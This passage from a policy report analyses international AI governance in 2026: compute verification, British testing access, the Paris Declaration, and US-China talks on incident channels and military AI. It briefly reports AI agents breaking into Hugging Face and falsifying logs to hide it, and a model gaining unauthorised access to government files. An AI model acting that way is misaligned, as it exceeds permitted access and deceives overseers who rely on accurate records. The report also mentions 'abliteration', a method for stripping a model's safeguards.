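**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Large projects need many people, any of whom might reveal a breach. If 50 people knew of a breach and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 64 per cent. With five people, it would be about 10 per cent. In practice, staff do not act independently, because a company or state can choose loyal people and frighten them. Baker and colleagues accept that the effectiveness of interviews and whistleblowing is unclear, and they warn that governments could abuse improved lie detectors.

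### How ready the methods are

| Method | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and location | Satellites, intelligence, existing export controls | A reliable way to find hidden or scattered chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Established practice from arms control | Permission, and protection against very small tampering devices |
| Records made by chips | Privacy features on some leading chips | Security against a determined great power |
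| Records made by network devices | Mature networking technology | Trusted devices, and proof that they work at scale |
| Power meters and repeated calculations | Basic methods | Accurate estimates, and tests for faked data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Methods that need little preparation | Evidence of how often they would work |

Harack and colleagues think that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new functions inside chips would take several years to reach enough machines. They rate detecting emergencies in computing as a "maybe" even after five years, and detailed rules for AI weapons would remain difficult to verify. Governments could already verify compliance with an agreement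 to pool resources for a common project.

Baker and colleagues are a little more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expect that cheaters could evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on personnel, and think any one could work alone if fully developed. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on personnel methods alone.

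The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because Miles Brundage is an author of both and neither tested a complete system. Baker and colleagues' working paper had not yet been through formal peer review. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about the technology, which strengthens their case, but their timetable depends on an effort that governments have not yet made. They also concede that no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and that fixing this will take years. A neutral data centre holding two rivals' secrets would be an obvious target.

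### When a partial check is enough

Governments may not need to wait for a complete verification system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that many of the best technical methods don't exist yet, but argues that greater access can often replace them. For example, inspectors inside a data centre can do some of the checks that a tamper-proof chip would do. The problem then becomes political rather than technical, because a state that fears for its secrets will object more to inspectors than to a chip.

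A narrower claim also needs fewer checks. If a developer claims only that the model on sale is the one Britain tested, or that it trained the model in a certain way, it has to account for just that model, and nobody needs to search for hidden data centres. But a claim that it has no stronger model elsewhere requires all four of the checks that Baker and colleagues list. Partial verification could therefore make mutual acceptance of test results much easier, but it would be of little help to an agreement on restraint.

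Some tools for the narrower claims already work. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic demonstrated a way to jointly inspect code and run it on several organisations' private data without revealing the data. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data secret even while a program is using it. Harack considers such technology "probably enough to get us started" with commercial models, but would not trust it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

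An imperfect check may be enough where there is little temptation to cheat, and it can also lead to a more thorough one. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an ambiguous finding could ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a pause in computing only if doubts remained. That would reduce the harm from false alarms, although a cheater could use the delay to finish the forbidden work.

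Any fixed limit will become harder to police as chips improve and developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer of them. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They think it should be used to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Even that requires someone to build and install verification equipment before an agreement depends on it. Harack and colleagues expect AI computing to remain largely unverifiable unless governments find the political will to build and install this equipment.

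## What developers and governments have done

If AI testing produced spillover, institutes and developers that had worked on tests together would begin to ask for guaranteed access, shared warnings or a common body, and governments would concede. The process can also reverse, when a government withdraws access because sharing has become inconvenient. Between September and November 2026, governments moved in both directions, mostly outside the Network.

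### The dispute over British access

The British institute tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies before release, but only with their permission. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

According to that article, the administration wanted to be sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners. The concern is reasonable, since an unreleased model could leak from any laboratory with access to it. But American officials had still not published the framework for their own tests, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to pass or how long a review might take.

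Earlier in the year, the administration had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Anthropic also did not give the British institute the newest version of Mythos, one of its most powerful models, and did not explain why. Bloomberg did not establish whether officials had asked Anthropic not to share it. Either way, a company that shares models voluntarily can stop without giving a reason.

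British officials played down the request, saying that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week to argue that the institute should have a leading role in AI safety. Burnham told business leaders that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

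The administration reversed its request within about three weeks. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced it the next day. The White House did not immediately explain its decision. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers talked to technology executives, but the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying.

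Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit). He was still very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

Joint testing can survive a disagreement only if no single member can withdraw the models, and here a request was enough to put access in doubt. The quick recovery is mildly encouraging, because the British government cared enough about access to fight for it and the American government found it easy to restore. But the reversal only allows American developers to share their models, without requiring them to do so.

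Ministers, executives and the White House settled the matter. In the accounts by Bloomberg and Reuters, the Network had no part in it, although both governments are members. The Telegraph described the restored access as preferential, which means Japan and Canada gained nothing from it. Officials there might decide to lobby Washington on their own, or they might conclude that a joint request from ten governments would be harder to refuse. Neofunctionalists would expect the joint request, but there is little sign of this so far. British ministers have looked to domestic law, through the proposed clause that would let them inspect foreign AI companies.

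The developers' behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI declined to comment on the September request, and neither company is on record defending the British tests, though executives may well have done so in private. Around the time of the reversal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation of AI. Several other technology executives had called for a coordinated global approach. Haas would have seen these calls as producers asking for wider authority. Asking also carries fairly little risk while the American president is rejecting such an approach.

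### What the Paris signatories promised

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Declaration, which the French government calls the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The declaration is not binding, as Global News reported, so its value depends on how precise its promises are. The table compares the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) with the six steps from a common test method to a common authority.

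| Step | What the signatories accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Common method | A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Who writes it, and by when |
| Comparable results | A standard format and a public repository for non-sensitive findings | Who decides what is sensitive, and who runs the repository |
| Agreed thresholds | Safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Any common limit |
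| Guaranteed access | Support for independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Any right to test |
| Incident reporting | The value of common categories and timely warnings | Any duty to warn other governments |
| A body that rules on disputes | Nothing | The whole question |

The evaluation framework is meant to cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model, a much wider scope than the Network's July guidance on automated tests. The signatories "recognize the role" that the Network and similar bodies can play in making methods and results comparable and accessible to countries in different regions. This is probably the best evidence of spillover so far, since heads of government gave a group of testing institutes a place in a plan that also includes developers. However, recognition gives the Network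 no money, staff or mandate, and the signatories could not instruct it without its other members.

The repository is the most concrete new idea. It could hold test results, risk assessments, benchmarking tools and procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In a year, it will be easy to check whether the repository exists. Somebody would have to maintain it, enforce the standard format and follow up with late contributors, so it could give governments a reason to hire their first shared staff. However, contributors may withhold sensitive findings. If each contributor decides what is sensitive, a developer could publish reassuring results and withhold a more important one.

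Developers of frontier models promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. Their promise on outside evaluation is more qualified, because the evaluation must be appropriate, proportionate and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already admits outside evaluators can carry on as before, and one that admits very few probably can too. Perfect compliance with this promise would therefore prove very little by Downs and colleagues' standard.

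Developers were less guarded about shutdowns, committing to mechanisms that can stop any model under their control, including during training and internal use. Most governments cannot observe either stage, so even a promise about them is new. An outsider would still need access to the developer's systems to check whether the mechanism worked. The mechanism also could not stop copies that other people had downloaded. The developers acknowledged the related danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a downloadable model's safeguards, but promised no particular measure against it.

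The text is weakest on incidents. The signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". A government could keep to this by holding one meeting and deciding no mechanism was needed. Wording like this usually means some negotiators wanted a mechanism and others would not accept one, though no record of the talks is public.

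Governments made a firmer promise to whistleblowers, committing to secure and confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Each government could set up such a channel by itself, without inspectors or new technology, and it might reveal problems that tests miss. But many of the employees with the most to report work in the United States, which did not sign, and it is doubtful how far a Norwegian or Canadian channel could protect them.

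The official versions differ on verification. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the subjects that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same sentence but omits the word. The difference may just be left over from an earlier draft. The Dutch text is otherwise detailed, but it never uses the word again, and none of the three main commitments explains how one signatory would check another.

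The signatories also accepted that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Testing institutes have had little to do with liability, so this widens the range of subjects under discussion, but it gives no common body more authority. If officials set up separate working groups on liability, incidents and evaluation, each answering to national ministers, Schmitter would call the result spill-around.

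### Who signed

The official lists of signatories do not match. Canada's has six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Canada also lists ten companies, while the Dutch list has nine because it omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The three extra governments may have joined late, since the declaration was open to new signatures, or a Dutch official may have copied a list of participants. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the French presidency's list of governments whose leaders took part, and those governments plus France are exactly the nine on the Dutch list.

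The difference matters because Britain coordinates the Network. Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, are on the shorter list of signatories, while four are on the longer one. Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union as a body appear on neither. Several governments outside the Network signed, although two of them, Finland and the Netherlands, are indirectly linked to it through the EU. Still, if joint testing had created the demand for a wider agreement, the governments that did the testing should have been the most eager to sign.

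The missing signatures also limit what the declaration can achieve. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but that his government did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. The Canadian technology site BetaKit pointed out that nobody had explained how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the two leading countries.

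CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Governments may also be poorly placed to do that follow-up themselves. Shortly before signing, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer that also signed. An official who found a serious fault in a Cohere model would reduce the value of the government's shares.

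### Security incidents or technical work

The declaration followed two security incidents involving OpenAI models. In July nearly 700 autonomous agents built with the models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by the American state broadcaster VOA. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. BetaKit presents the declaration as a response to worries about rogue agents. Macron spoke of "real risks to our collective security", and one of the three parts of the text concerns warnings.

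But the incidents cannot have started the process. According to ABC Color, the Paris meeting continued contacts between political leaders and AI companies that began at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The idea of monitoring incidents together is even older and appeared in the 2024 Seoul statement. At most, the incidents changed the pace or content of the process, or people's willingness to attend.

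The case that technical work led to the declaration is weaker. In it, the signatories list the efforts that led up to it: the G7's Hiroshima process, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, the Évian meeting, a UN Security Council meeting and a public call for control of frontier models. All were political meetings, pledges or appeals rather than joint tests. The declaration mentions the Network only afterwards, as something that could help. Most likely, leaders decided what they wanted and then looked for an existing body that could do part of it.

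Drafts of the declaration would help to settle the question. If a June draft already mentioned the repository, common categories of incident and the Network, the July attack added little. If the section on warnings appeared only in August, the attack probably produced it. It would also help to know who proposed the sentence about the Network. The proposal would be evidence for spillover if it came from an institute director who had struggled with scores that did not match, but not if it came from a presidential adviser looking for something to cite.

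A comparison between countries, based on very few cases, suggests that an incident can persuade a government to act without persuading it to act jointly with others. Australia appears on neither list, although it had suffered an incident and was already in the Network. That same month, it announced a domestic law requiring independent evaluation.

These events partly fit Jones, Kelemen and Meunier's "failing forward" account, in which crises lead to partial repairs of incomplete institutions. Governments left incident reporting voluntary in 2024, serious incidents followed, and in 2026 a group of governments took a small step towards filling the gap. The fit is only loose because a different group took that step, rather than the Network's members meeting in a crisis to repair their own institution.

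### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI safety without going through any of these bodies. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security. Bessent was meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two also discussed tariffs, so the same senior officials were handling both AI and trade. Sedensky does not mention institutes that test models.

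After the summit, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting due by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments said they had also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had settled what kind of incident would justify a call or what each side would have to reveal.

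The channel's usefulness depends on those details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutions. The United States has started on the domestic system. In October, a new White House task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models.

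Specialists disagree about where the threshold for a call should be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo thinks an agent that gets into websites in either country without permission would be a likely trigger, which would mean far more calls. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Admitting an accident may prevent a crisis, but a government that ordered an attack would not want to announce it.

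A channel for reporting accidents therefore mostly solves a coordination problem. If a stray American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, both governments want China to know that it was an accident before anyone retaliates. In the repeated game, the channel lowers the rate of false alarms (*f*). It does much less to improve detection (*q*), because each government reports only what it chooses to. Two rivals can strongly want such a channel and still be unable to agree on any limit to what their developers build.

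On 10 November Bessent described more ambitious plans. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command. These topics are close to the Network's subject, and the exchange would involve China, whose absence most limits the Network. Bucknall and colleagues considered evaluation one of the riskier areas for rivals to share. Limiting the exchange to general procedure would avoid much of that risk, but each side would learn less.

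Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His position had been similar in September, when China's account of the Washington talks referred to jointly preventing misuse and abuse (Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*). The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

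A day later, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In the same interview he said, more narrowly, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A missile-defence system that fires by itself might break the wider version but comply with the narrower one. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions other safeguards but does not specify them.

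Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen to keep humans in charge of military AI. No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA, and neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In Lima two years earlier, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that affirmation. The Shenzhen understanding is broader but less well documented. A human can also be involved without deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

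| Subject | What was in writing | What was working by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A White House fact sheet from September, with agreement from both governments | Not operating in mid-November; senior officials contacted each other directly |
| Dialogue on AI | The same fact sheet | The leaders had met; no detailed programme was public |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's prepared remarks | No announced result |
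| Humans in military decisions | No joint text | No explanation of how it would work |
| Limits on China's remote use of advanced chips | American rules of 16 November | The US government had issued the rules, over Chinese objections |

The information about the incident channel comes from Reuters interviews with three people briefed on the preparations, cited by VOA (2026), so the channel may have opened since. The rivalry continued alongside the talks, as the last row of the table shows. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese users' ability to rent computing power on advanced chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, and the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

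These rules also complicate some proposals for an international body. Belfield's plan, for example, relies on access to chips as a reward for regulation. If China expects the United States to restrict chips whatever China does about safety, it has no reason to accept inspection in exchange for access. Chip controls can support an AI agreement only if the governments that impose them are willing to relax them for countries that comply.

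Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He argued that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. According to the formal argument, the temptation to break a promise of restraint is greatest in roughly this situation. Trump has used the same reasoning in public, saying that a slowdown would help China catch up.

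### Rival ideas of global rules

Trump and Xi have taken opposite positions on global AI rules. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would control or stifle the technology, although he added that people had to watch it and be careful. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for cooperation on AI safety. China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

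Neither position should be taken entirely at face value. Trump rejected global regulation, yet his officials agreed to a channel with China, ordered reports of incidents and had recently decided which foreign government could test American models. His administration is evidently willing to control AI if it keeps that control itself. Xi risks little by calling for cooperation while the United States is refusing it. An offer to let outsiders check something, such as the number of chips in one data centre, would be a better test of China's intentions, but neither Xi's reported remarks nor the Chinese accounts of the two summits include such an offer.

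American officials have found it easier to cooperate with chosen partners. In mid-November the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect AI supply chains and to stop theft and smuggling of the technology. Six of the signatories are members of the Network: Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. That is more members than signed the Paris Declaration on either list. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that her government opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

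Several governments joined an agreement on the security of AI technology more readily than one on testing it, although Hoffmann expected governments to cooperate on economic matters but not on security. This makes sense because the San Francisco Declaration is mainly about keeping technology from rivals outside the group, so its members have similar interests and give up little to one another. The Paris Declaration, by contrast, is about risks from the signatories' own companies. Moravcsik would add that the six members followed the government on whose technology they most depend.

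On 29 September 2026, six American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a separate voluntary agreement with the Trump administration, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to "self-police" (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

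Google and Meta signed the accord in Washington but not the declaration in Paris six weeks later, while OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. This suggests that developers respond first to the government that can most help or harm them. The accord could still be useful abroad if external auditors produced reports that foreign governments could read, because the Network's members would then learn about companies they cannot inspect. But the accord is a private arrangement between companies and one president, and developers could also use it to tell other governments that someone was already checking them.

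### The United Nations and the G20

The United Nations has the broadest membership and the weakest powers. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The panel assesses research but does not tell governments what to do, which makes it similar to the expert commission that Ho and colleagues called a promising first step. It could help governments agree on the dangers, but it has no power to obtain an unreleased model, and its reports will depend heavily on what developers and national institutes choose to publish.

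The Security Council also met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, the same week that the American request about British testing became public. Unlike the panel or the dialogue, the council can make decisions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the council could not act against a developer in either country without that country's consent.

In October about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international body for AI. Haas's theory includes demands of this kind, but from groups with a direct interest in the first shared task, such as steelmakers who wanted cheaper transport for their ore. A request from companies that have to repeat the same test in ten countries would be closer to his mechanism. The scientists look more like Mitrany's experts, who see a common problem and want an agency to handle it. Governments find it easier to ignore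 experts than to ignore employers. The letter would be stronger evidence for Haas's theory if many of the signatories worked at the testing institutes and had concluded from that work that the present arrangement was inadequate.

In 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, whose members include both the United States and China. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Burnham intended to put AI at the front of the agenda and draw on the AI Security Institute's expertise. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said governments might monitor models differently even as they exchanged more information about risk. Takaichi's remark fairly describes what the Network's members have agreed so far, and perhaps what a larger group could accept.

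Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would give the Network's methods an audience far beyond its ten members. If Britain is still coordinating the Network then, its officials could present a tested procedure to Chinese, Indian and Brazilian ministers, who could use it without joining a group of like-minded governments. But the G20 has no permanent secretariat, and each host sets the agenda for one year. It also works by consensus, so Burnham would need Trump's agreement to anything that resembled global regulation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.
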